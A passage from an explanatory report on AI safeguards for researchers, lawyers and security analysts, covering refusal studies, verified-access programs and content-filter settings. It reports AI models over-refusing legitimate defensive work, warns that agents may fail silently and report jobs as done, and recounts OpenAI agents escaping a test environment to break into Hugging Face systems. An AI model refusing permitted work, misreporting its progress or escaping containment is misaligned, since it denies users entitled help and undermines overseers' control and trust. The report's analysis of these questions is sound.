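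Someone who didn't know, and had no reason to believe, that a file contained such information also has a reasonable excuse. This matters for large archives, since a historian who downloads 10,000 files may not have read them all. But if a model's summary identifies one of them as an attack manual, the historian knows what it is and has to rely on the research purpose as an excuse. Translating the manual would probably count as making a new record, which needs the same excuse. Sharing the translation could fall under separate offenses.

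The defense also doesn't oblige an AI provider to process the file. The provider can still block it or close the historian's account.

There is little public evidence on how well universities protect these researchers. Universities UK advises its member universities to register security-sensitive material through research ethics procedures and to store it on secure university servers instead of personal computers. A dated approval can help show that a file was for research. Uploading the file to a model run by an outside provider sends a copy outside that storage, so the approval should cover whether the project may do this and which provider it will use. Gardella and colleagues avoided such uploads by running every model locally, even though the Uruguayan authorities had cleared their 175 pages for release.

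## Threat intelligence: proving a defensive purpose

A university's approval may help a historian explain to a court why they have a terrorist manual, but a model asked to translate the manual can't check that approval. A model also can't check a threat-intelligence analyst's authorization, and the analyst's questions closely resemble the requests that cyber safeguards are meant to stop.

### Two sides, one vocabulary

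According to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), one team at a large security company monitors criminal forums in several languages, and another analyzes large numbers of malicious software (malware) samples. A language model could translate the forum threads, explain what a sample does, or search thousands of log entries (records of computer activity) for traces of an intruder.

Much of threat intelligence consists of asking how attacks work. To remove malware that survives a restart, an analyst has to find out how it survives, and someone writing such malware needs to know the same thing. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user asking "how does this persistence mechanism work?", which either of them might ask. WeLiveSecurity reports that some malware now contains text meant to frustrate analysis by AI tools, so when a model refuses to help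 an analyst, the attacker may have planned the refusal.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses another ambiguous request, to scan private code for common weaknesses. Either the code's owner or someone preparing a break-in might ask for this. The proposed framework rates a request by how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much risk the attack carries, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate users ask for such things, and how technically complex the task is.

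A summary of a published malware report would probably do well on these ratings, since defenders often need one and an attacker could read the report anyway. The method doesn't require guessing a stranger's intentions, but it can't settle cases where the same answer would be very useful to both defenders and attackers.

### 2,390 requests from a student competition

Campbell and colleagues studied requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems while professionals attack them. They analyzed 2,390 conversations, each with one request and one answer. Every request had a legitimate defensive purpose, but the models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. The 291 include deflections and vague advice as well as outright refusals.

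The three models date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. If all three had answered every request, there would have been 7,170 answers, so each model probably received different requests. Differences in the requests may explain part of the gap in refusal rates.

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways into a system) | 43.8% |
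| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Refusals add up when a model works through several steps by itself. If it refused each step independently at these rates, it would get through all of incident response, malware analysis and hardening only 30% of the time (0.811 × 0.657 × 0.562). A person can reword a refused request, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently and report the job as done.

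### What set off the refusals

The team looked for 11 terms associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained at least one of these terms and 11.2% of the rest. But the published percentages imply that only about 118 requests contained any of the terms, and that models refused about 36 of them. The terms therefore can't explain about seven-eighths of the 291 refusals.

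The team trained classifiers to predict whether a model would refuse a request. They measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. A classifier that used only attack terms and claims of authorization scored 0.572, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. One that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, scored 0.827.

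Refused requests also tended to resemble each other. On average, models had refused 32.7% of the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused one, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered one.

This suggests that the models reacted more to how close a request came to a harmful subject than to particular words, so an analyst can't expect to avoid refusals by replacing a few terms. The comparison slightly favors embeddings, though, because they also capture topic and style, while a term that appears in only 5% of requests could never predict most refusals, however strongly the models reacted to it.

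### When students mentioned their permission

Some students mentioned that they were authorized, for example by naming the competition or saying they were on the "blue team", the defending side. Models refused 21.8% of these requests and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues had a model rewrite the requests to remove such statements, the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%.

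The evidence for this effect is limited. The percentages imply that about 130 requests claimed authorization, so the fall from 21.8% to 13.7% is a difference of roughly ten refusals. The highest rate in this part of the study, 50.0% for requests with both an attack term and a claim of authorization, appears to be five refusals out of ten.

The rewriting also changed parts of the requests other than the claim. One student wanted a tool that would try default passwords across a network, to train a team for a competition. The rewritten request, which the model answered in full, still mentioned a "cybersecurity challenge". Models can answer the same request differently on different tries, and the team doesn't report resending the original wording for comparison.

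A safer reading is that stating a defensive purpose didn't reliably help. That fits the earlier results, in which models kept refusing to process religious texts and interviews with gun-violence survivors even when given a description of the material or the research.

### How the study counted refusals

Software counted the refusals by searching the answers for set phrases. These included "I can't help", but also "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which might easily appear in a helpful answer about malware or firewall settings. Counting such answers as refusals could explain part of the high rates for malware analysis and hardening. Those categories may also contain few requests, since seven refusals out of 16 would give 43.8%.

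Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The software had marked 50% of them as refusals, the researchers marked 35%, and the two agreed on 80%. So 35 of the 100 answers the software marked weren't refusals, and it missed five that were.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but the check doesn't establish this. The software marked half of the sample as refusals but only 12.2% of the full set, so the sample can't be representative. If 5% of the 2,099 unmarked answers were also refusals, they would roughly cancel out the answers wrongly marked as refusals, and the overall rate could be about right even though many individual labels were wrong.

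The study tested single requests rather than long documents, which is a bigger limitation for analysts. Models refused none of the students' requests about log analysis, but two years' worth of newer models did worse when a company gave them the logs of a real attack.

### 17,000 log entries

In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's security team tried to use AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct what the intruder had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models blocked these requests because the logs contained real attack commands and code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

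After this context-driven over-refusal, the team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company.

Individual researchers have described similar problems through the year:

- In April, security researchers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, found that earlier flagged material in a session could block even simple follow-up messages, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). They had to start again from scratch. An analyst who loads a malware report and then asks thirty questions about it could lose the whole session this way.
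- In June, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force complained that Claude Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post if it had some connection to cybersecurity. InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від Anthropic* (2026) relays this from TechCrunch.
- A security practitioner named Krell told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 because the safeguards on newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis.
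- In November, a product engineer asked Claude Code to look for weaknesses in his own product. It found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work, as he recounts in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026).

These accounts can't provide a rate. The closest figures for recent systems come from the misuse probes described earlier, which flagged about 6% to 7% of harmless single requests about security. Those tests measured detectors on selected data, so a finished product could block a larger or smaller share.

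Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, advises security teams to measure how often AI models refuse their requests. A useful count would include jobs that came back incomplete or that a weaker model finished, and would separate short questions from long files.

### Do safeguards burden defenders more than attackers?

Hugging Face calls its experience "the asymmetry problem". Campbell and colleagues and Cisco Talos make the same complaint, and together their argument runs roughly as follows:

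1. Defenders mostly rely on models that providers host, and they follow the providers' rules.
2. Safeguards on those models block a significant part of legitimate defensive work.
3. Attackers can use models without such safeguards, and those models are good enough for attacks.
4. The safeguards therefore cost defenders time and cost attackers little.
5. During an attack, lost time helps the attacker, so the safeguards leave defenders worse off overall.

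Good evidence shows that safeguards block legitimate work, though the rate is uncertain. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also supports the claim about attackers' models. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published in November 2026, described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

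A provider's filters can't affect an open model that attackers run themselves. But access bought from a reseller may lead to a hosted model, whose provider can still filter requests and close the account. If attackers pay for that access, some presumably want something open models don't give them, though it may only be convenience.

#### Other reasons defenders fall behind

The NCSC's account less strongly supports the idea that model refusals decide whether attackers or defenders win. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. A company that had accidentally left a key in its code was exposed whether or not a model would read its logs.

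David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defense is still immature. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, he quotes a maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. For example, a defender who wants to shut down a vulnerable server may have to persuade everyone who depends on it, and removing the safeguards from every model would not change that.

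The Hugging Face case is also weak evidence about how criminals choose models. The intruders were OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment, and OpenAI had deliberately removed their safeguards for the test, according to Cisco Talos. The case does show that a defender lost access to the best models at a bad moment.

#### If open models are good enough

The argument has an internal tension. If open models are good enough for attackers, they should also suit many defenders. Hugging Face completed its analysis with an open model, and KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) reports that the product engineer did the same after switching to GLM 5.3 on a European host. But if open models are much worse, safeguards on the best models do withhold something from attackers.

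Cisco Talos answers that most defenders can't switch models quickly. Running open models is Hugging Face's business, while a typical security team lacks the hardware and the specialists. This argument is convincing, but it supports a narrower conclusion, that the burden falls mainly on small teams and on anyone who has to find a second model during an attack. Hugging Face recommends having one ready beforehand and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

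#### What safeguards take from attackers

Safeguards can also slow some attackers down. For example, the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 now blocks a bypass, so attackers who relied on that bypass need another one or a different model. Cisco Talos reports that when providers banned state-sponsored groups, the groups moved to models they host themselves, so a ban forces a capable group to move but doesn't stop it. Matt Suiche, a security specialist quoted by InternetUA, found Fable's filters clumsy but thought it better to start strict and loosen them gradually than to let dangerous requests through by accident.

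How much attackers lose depends on how far the best models are ahead of the alternatives, and the evidence on this is mixed. The security company Aisle used smaller, cheaper public models to reproduce many of Anthropic's published examples of what its restricted Mythos model could do, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. However, repeating a published result is easier than getting it first. On December 1, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned organizations about the strongest models' progress. Two of these models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If open models can't yet do the same, safeguards on the strongest models can deny attackers more than before.

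None of these sources measures how much safeguards delay each side, so the general argument remains unproven. It is most convincing for reading and explaining attacks that have already happened, where a refusal may delay a defender by hours but barely hinders the attacker, who already has the code. It is much less convincing for finding unknown weaknesses or building new attacks with the most capable models.

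### Why a typed claim is weak evidence

A provider that wants to loosen its safeguards for defenders first has to recognize them. It can't rely on users saying they are defenders, because attackers can say so just as easily. A claim is useful evidence only if defenders are more likely to make it than attackers are.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model about a piece of malware, and 950 of them are defenders.

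| What the provider knows about the user | Defenders | Attackers | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Claims authorization, as 20% of both groups do | 190 | 10 | 5% |
| Claims authorization, as 20% of defenders and 60% of attackers do | 190 | 30 | 14% |
| Passed an identity check, as 50% of defenders and 2% of attackers do | 475 | 1 | 0.2% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a claim of authorization can make it more likely that the user is an attacker. Attackers expect refusals, so they have more reason to add an excuse. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate these claims with attempts to trick them. Every user in the competition was a defender, so treating a claim there as a sign of trickery was always a mistake. Even in the third row of the table, 86% of the people who claim authorization are honest, so a model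 that refused them all would mostly refuse defenders.

Stating a purpose can still help by telling the model what kind of answer is needed. If an analyst asks how to detect an infection, and not just how the malware works, the model can more easily give an answer that is of little use to an attacker.

### Instructions from an operator and checks outside the conversation

An operator, the business that builds an application on a provider's model, can describe its users in the system prompt. This description is somewhat better evidence than a user's own claim, because ordinary users can't edit the system prompt and the provider can hold the operator responsible, since it has an account and has accepted the provider's terms. But an attacker can also open an account and write a system prompt that describes the users as a security team. Campbell and colleagues suspect that such a description could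 increase refusals, though they didn't test this. A separate filter that checks only the attached log may also ignore the operator's instructions.

Identity checks, by contrast, happen outside the conversation. The provider examines the customer's identity and purpose in advance, then records a permission on the account. If the safeguards read the permission from the account, no text typed into a prompt or planted in a document can create it. The check helps only if every relevant safeguard uses the result.

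Having to prove a defensive purpose also burdens honest users. The product engineer objected that Anthropic's process required an identity document, took several business days, ended any exemption from data retention and could still lead to rejection, while criminals needed nobody's approval. Anthropic's usage policy already allows people to test systems they own, KIberblick points out, so the engineer would have had to apply for an exemption to do something the rules permitted.

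Approval that takes several days comes too late once a break-in has started, so a security team would need to apply beforehand. The check also confirms who holds an account but doesn't show how that person will use each answer. An employee can misuse the access, and a thief can sell it to the kind of reseller that the NCSC describes. A provider therefore has reason to keep monitoring even its most trusted customers, although their files may contain stolen passwords and details of a client's break-in.

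## Special access, adjustable filters and self-hosted models

A legitimate user can get looser safeguards by passing a provider's identity check. Some customers can also adjust the content filter themselves, and anyone with suitable hardware can download a model and run it without a provider. The table compares the main arrangements, including those on Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to models from several companies.

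| Arrangement | Who is checked | What loosens | What stays fixed | Who watches afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI with modified filters | The customer, by Microsoft | Filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm | The model's own refusals, and perhaps some filters | Microsoft, unless it grants a separate exemption |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Employees, by their administrator | The same filters, for text | Image filters and several other protections | Not specified |
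| Google's Gemini | Nobody, for the basic setting | Filters for hate, harassment, sexual and dangerous content | Filters for child abuse material and personal data | Google, with exemptions |
| Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the model and the use | Filters that the customer sets up | Detection of known child abuse images, and the model maker's rules | Mostly software |
| OpenAI and Anthropic cyber programs | The person or organization, by the provider | Cyber safeguards | Safeguards on other subjects | The provider |
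| Self-hosting | Nobody | Every filter outside the model | The model's training, unless someone changes it | Only the institution itself |

### Microsoft's severity levels

The definitions that Microsoft publishes for each severity level show what Azure OpenAI's default threshold, medium, means for the historian and the lawyer:

| Category | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Slurs quoted in a research paper or dictionary | Dehumanizing insults, Holocaust denial | Propaganda that calls for violence against a group |
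| Violence | Mentions of violent acts or deaths at low intensity | References to the Holocaust or terrorist groups, even without endorsement | Terrorist propaganda, references to forced labor or stalking |

By these definitions, the default setting could block a neutral sentence about the Holocaust. But the same guide rates violent terms used in history and education as safe, so the classifier could reasonably block the sentence or allow it.

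Every customer can set the filter to block only high-severity text. That should let the sentence about the Holocaust through. It wouldn't help with a newspaper that calls for violence, or with much of the evidence in the trafficking case, because references to forced labor count as high-severity.

Two more settings need Microsoft's approval. "Annotate only" returns each text's category and severity without blocking anything, and "No filters" turns blocking off. A moderation team would probably prefer "Annotate only" because the team could then compare the filter's ratings with the model's labels.

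According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, only managed customers may apply, and "it is not possible to become a managed customer" currently. Another Microsoft page says customers in an "eligible program" may also apply. A history department with neither an account team nor a place in such a program can't apply.

Advice from Microsoft's forum staff doesn't always match the documentation. In *Azure AI Foundry Agent*, JDA (2026) described a forensic engineering firm whose tool searched case files about workplace accidents. The violence filter blocked answers about forklift accidents. A staff member replied that only managed-customer approval would help and that there was no public application form, although the documentation links to one. Applicants who use the form can still be turned down, as nonplasmic (2025) was in *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*.

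It is also unclear what an approved customer can switch off. *Modified Content Filters / Managed Customer access* (van Halen, 2025), a question on an unofficial mirror of the forum, comes from the founder of a cold-case investigation service who wanted to make the Epstein files searchable for journalists and researchers. According to the reply on the mirror, no customer can disable protections covering sexual content involving minors, explicit violence or real-world exploitation. But according to Microsoft's documentation, approved customers can have full control over the filters for violence and sexual content. The documentation is probably the better guide, but a team with evidence involving minors should get a written answer before it builds anything.

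The forensic firm had set every category to "LOW", which may not have been the loosest setting. Microsoft's guide to severity levels describes the "low" threshold as the least restrictive, but that threshold flags everything of low severity or above, so it flags the most content. A user could check which way the setting works by sending a few passages of known severity.

Customers can also choose a filter configuration for each text request. A university could therefore use a looser configuration for the propaganda project and keep the default for everyone else. Microsoft trained and tested the filter on eight languages, including English, German and Chinese, and warns that its accuracy may vary in others.

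### A switch that the employer controls

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, comes closest to a program for lawyers and moderators. Microsoft names content moderation, investigations, law enforcement and legal review as examples of work that may need its "harmful content protection" setting. It works like this:

1. The organization's administrator puts the employees who need access into a group.
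2. A policy gives that group a switch in Copilot, which nobody else sees.
3. An employee turns the protection off for one conversation, and it stays off until that conversation ends.
4. The next conversation starts with the protection on.

Microsoft finished rolling out the setting in September 2025, according to Topedia's *Admins can configure harmful content protection in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and it has no effect until an administrator assigns it. In *INFO*, kurtsh (2026) also lists social workers and medical staff among the intended users.

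The administrator can find out which employees are working on a trafficking case, while a provider would have to rely on documents and attestations. But the setting doesn't affect images, which could be a problem for scanned evidence. Defenses against instructions hidden in documents stay on, as do the copyright and biosecurity protections. Microsoft also warns that the unprotected answers may violate its code of conduct for AI services, even though the customer is using the setting as intended.

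Processing 50,000 messages through chat would be impractical, but the switch would suit a lawyer who needs help with a few dozen difficult documents that another tool has failed to score. Microsoft hasn't published figures on how much blocked material the switch recovers.

No similar arrangement seems to exist for archives or historians. A university that uses Copilot could add historians to the group, but they would face the same limits.

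### Google and Amazon

Google's adjustable filters used to be on by default, but since Gemini 2.5 Flash they have been off unless the customer turns them on, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. Google's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* tells moderators to turn them off so they don't interfere with the work. A historian starting today may therefore never encounter the filters that blocked sentences of the Ottoman memoir, though the model itself can still refuse.

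Moderators who want the filter's scores without any blocking need Google's BLOCK_NONE setting. Google restricts access to that setting, and the unrestricted "off" setting doesn't return scores.

Two filters always stay on. One blocks child sexual abuse material, and the other blocks answers that contain sensitive personal information. The second could affect the lawyer, because a summary of a trafficking file might include a victim's passport number. Asking for a label instead would avoid the block, since a label contains no personal data.

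Google's filters have two practical advantages for long projects. The response has separate codes for harmful content, prohibited content, personal data and answers that reached the length limit, so a lawyer can log the likely cause of each failure. Google also doesn't change the adjustable filter for a model version after release, so a historian who stays with one version won't have a later volume fail because the filter changed.

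Afterwards, software looks for signs of abuse, and authorized employees may read flagged prompts. By default, Google exempts customers from this logging if they have a master agreement, which is a separately signed contract. Other customers can apply to opt out. Google warns that opting out may not be possible for models it classes as "Advanced AI", which include Anthropic's.

On Amazon Bedrock, customers set up additional filters themselves, so a team can leave them out. Amazon says the service still checks for known child sexual abuse material, and rejects and reports any match. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's staff normally have no access to customers' data, but the service stores inputs and outputs for certain models.

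The model maker's rules apply too. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, advises public bodies to read those rules before building anything, because they may restrict work in criminal justice or surveillance. Some restrictions are absolute, but customers can ask the model maker for an exception to others.

### OpenAI's cyber program

OpenAI and Anthropic both run verified-access programs, but only for cybersecurity. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added stricter checks for higher levels of access in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. TestingCatalog reported that the expansion would take in thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Those figures were OpenAI's stated goals at the time and don't show how many people it has admitted.

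OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* sets out three levels for GPT-5.5:

- Anyone can use the ordinary model with its standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders get the same model with more precise safeguards, for work such as malware analysis.
- A smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialized version for work such as authorized break-in tests.

The middle level should cover most of a threat-intelligence analyst's work. OpenAI has since released newer models, so an applicant should ask which ones the approval includes.

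Applicants describe their organization, their work and the account they plan to use. They may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Approval doesn't remove every refusal or stop OpenAI from keeping data. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page under the program's newer name, says the checks won't prevent all misuse.

### Glasswing and Anthropic's three tiers

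In April 2026, Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organizations so they could secure their software.

The Cyber Verification Program began the same month, with a single level of access to Anthropic's less restricted models. In October, Anthropic divided it into three tiers, added later Mythos models and moved the Glasswing members into the highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the current conditions:

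| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Malware analysis, incident response | Authorized break-in tests | Tests of power grids, flight systems or bank transfer networks |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

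The limits apply to each organization, and Anthropic doesn't say how many organizations it has admitted. An individual needs a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also supplies its registration number, describes its security work and confirms that it protects its accounts.

For an analyst, Defense Access removes some of the obstacles described in the last section. In October, the target for a decision from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* was still seven business days, but according to AppSec Santa (2026), one researcher had a request blocked in the morning and was approved that afternoon.

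Approval covers an organization's work on its own systems. A threat-intelligence company that uses Claude for clients needs a second approval, and the clients may receive only finished work that the company's staff have reviewed. OpenAI's stricter rules don't allow access to extend to customers at all. Either set of rules could affect a small firm whose whole business is analyzing other companies' malware.

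Anthropic requires program members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Organizations already exempt from this requirement for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. The program loosens only the cyber safeguards, so other safeguards could still block a document about a biological weapon in an analyst's archive. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may also block some permitted security work.

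How often they do so is unknown. Neither program publishes its approval rate, the refusal rate before and after approval, or the number of members it has caught misusing their access. A department deciding whether to apply has little evidence beyond individual stories.

### Governments

Government bodies have separate procedures but no general exemption. Microsoft has a separate form for Azure Government customers who want modified filters, and it offers the Copilot switch in its government cloud. OpenAI runs a government version of Trusted Access with additional terms. Its ordinary terms require customers to cover certain costs if misuse of their access harms someone else, but OpenAI waives this requirement for government bodies that can't legally agree to it.

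Anthropic lets government teams that test security apply for Red Team Access. It accepts evidence such as staff certifications or a redacted test report from them, instead of the accreditations it asks of commercial firms. It is more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those customers might pass the capability on or use it for something else. A firm that analyzes malware for the police could find it harder to get access than one that does the same work for a bank.

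The US government also helps decide who gets Specialized Access. Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit more organizations, including some abroad. A power company outside the US would in effect need approval from both Anthropic and the US government.

### Running a model in-house

An institution that runs an open-weight model on its own computers sends nothing to a provider, so outside filters can't block the files and outside employees can't read them. Hugging Face's security team and the researchers working on the Uruguayan archive both kept sensitive material in-house this way.

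The institution also controls the version, so a downloaded model stays the same throughout a five-year project, while a hosted one may change or disappear. This helps a historian who wants uniform wording across many volumes.

If an institution rents an open model from a hosting company instead of running it itself, its files leave the building and the host may add a filter, as happened in Young and Moody's test. A downloaded model still refuses some requests because its developer trained it to, and several of the small open models described earlier refused a great deal. The institution can try another model or retrain the one it has, but retraining takes expertise and can also weaken refusals it wants to keep.

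An institution that avoids hosted models may have to use a less capable model. That will rarely matter for sorting mail or summarizing a log, and the open model that Hugging Face used was good enough to reconstruct a break-in. It could matter more for rare languages or bad handwriting, where models are still improving quickly.

The strongest open models also need expensive hardware. A department with one ordinary workstation would have to use a much smaller model and would notice the difference more.

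Self-hosting also removes the protection of a provider's monitoring, which might catch someone using a stolen account or an employee who has started asking for attack plans. With a self-hosted model, nobody will notice such misuse unless the institution keeps its own logs and someone reads them. Those logs will contain the same victims' statements and passwords as the files, so they need the same protection.

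### One mailbox, five routes

There seems to be no published test of these routes on the same files, so the costs have to come from an invented example. Take the lawyer's mailbox of 50,000 messages, and assume the following:

- Microsoft's filter would rate 3,000 messages as medium and 1,000 as high. Google's fixed filters would stop 100.
- Running a model costs $200 on every route, roughly the price of 40 million tokens at $5 per million.
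- A person reads every blocked message, which takes about 13 hours per 1,000 and costs $50 an hour.
- Setting up a model in-house takes 40 hours of staff time at the same rate.

| Route | Messages blocked | Staff time | Total cost | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI, default filter | 4,000 | 53 hours | $2,870 | The team runs out of time to read them all |
| Azure OpenAI, blocking only high severity | 1,000 | 13 hours | $870 | The blocked messages are the most serious ones |
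| Azure OpenAI, "Annotate only" | 0 | Time to apply | $200 plus the application | Microsoft may say no |
| Gemini, adjustable filters off | 100 | 1.3 hours | $270 | Evidence about children may be missing |
| Self-hosted open model | 0 | 40 hours | $2,200 | The model makes more mistakes, and no outsider notices misuse |

The model can still refuse or misjudge a message on every route. On the hosted routes, the provider's employees may also read flagged messages unless the firm has an exemption.

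Self-hosting is worth the expense mainly for firms with many cases. It saves about $670 in reading costs per mailbox compared with the second route, so a firm recovers the $2,000 setup cost after three mailboxes. Repairs and updates, which this estimate leaves out, would push the break-even point later.

The hosted route's accuracy depends on whether someone reads the messages it fails to score. In the discovery example, its recall was 96% if someone did and 81% if nobody did. A self-hosted model that scored every message would therefore have to beat 96% if the lawyer reads the unscored messages, but only 81% if the lawyer doesn't. This makes a weaker model that scores everything the better choice for a team that won't read the unscored messages.

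The cyber programs wouldn't change any of these figures, because the filters that block the trafficking evidence are unrelated to cybersecurity. But an analyst with 50,000 malware reports would lose 3,000 or more if a provider's safeguards flagged harmless requests about them at the 6% to 7% rate found in the misuse probes. Verified access should reduce that number, but nobody outside the providers knows by how much. Before relying on it, the analyst could send the same few hundred reports before and after approval and compare the failures.

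### Stolen access, small institutions and private judges

Someone who steals a verified account also gets its looser safeguards, and an approved employee can lend access to a friend. The programs address these risks mainly through security rules. For Defense Access, Anthropic requires a second login step and keys that expire within seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From December 15, 2026, the company will stop accepting these keys and require a login method that resists phishing. Red Team members must also run background checks.

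These rules do little against an employee who misuses a valid login, but imperfect vetting can still be useful. In the earlier example, an identity check let through 475 defenders and one attacker. If attackers then took over five of the defenders' accounts, they would hold 6 of the 476 accounts, or 1.3%, compared with 5% among unchecked users. The objection is still partly right, because each of those attackers could do more with the looser safeguards than without them.

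Small institutions have a stronger complaint, because Microsoft's rule selects customers by their business relationship with Microsoft, which is weak evidence of whether their work is legitimate. Bell's startup and the forensic engineers ran into this rule, and a local archive probably would too. Both cyber programs accept individuals, which weakens any reply from a company that vetting costs money and that large customers are easier to hold responsible. Anthropic also lets a small testing firm without formal accreditation qualify for Red Team Access with a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and a redacted example of recent work.

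A similar route for historians wouldn't be hard to design. Historians could give a provider their university ethics approval, the name of the archive and a list of the collections, which is more than most cyber applicants can show about their future requests. The likely obstacle is that historians of extremism are a small market.

Another question is whether a private company should decide who counts as legitimate. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's program to banks' "know your customer" checks and wonders whether the program's purpose is safety or protection from lawsuits. Accountability matters more than the motive. Banks' checks are required by law and supervised by regulators, whereas Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants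 can try again after seven days, but the program's terms mention no outside appeal.

Providers can fairly argue that someone has to decide who gets access, and that a company has good reason to be careful if it would share the blame for an attack. Users who disagree can go to a competitor or download an open model. A security company with its own servers can realistically do this, but a freelance historian or a two-person law firm may have no alternative if the provider refuses. These smaller users would gain most if providers published their criteria and rejection rates and allowed independent review of refusals.
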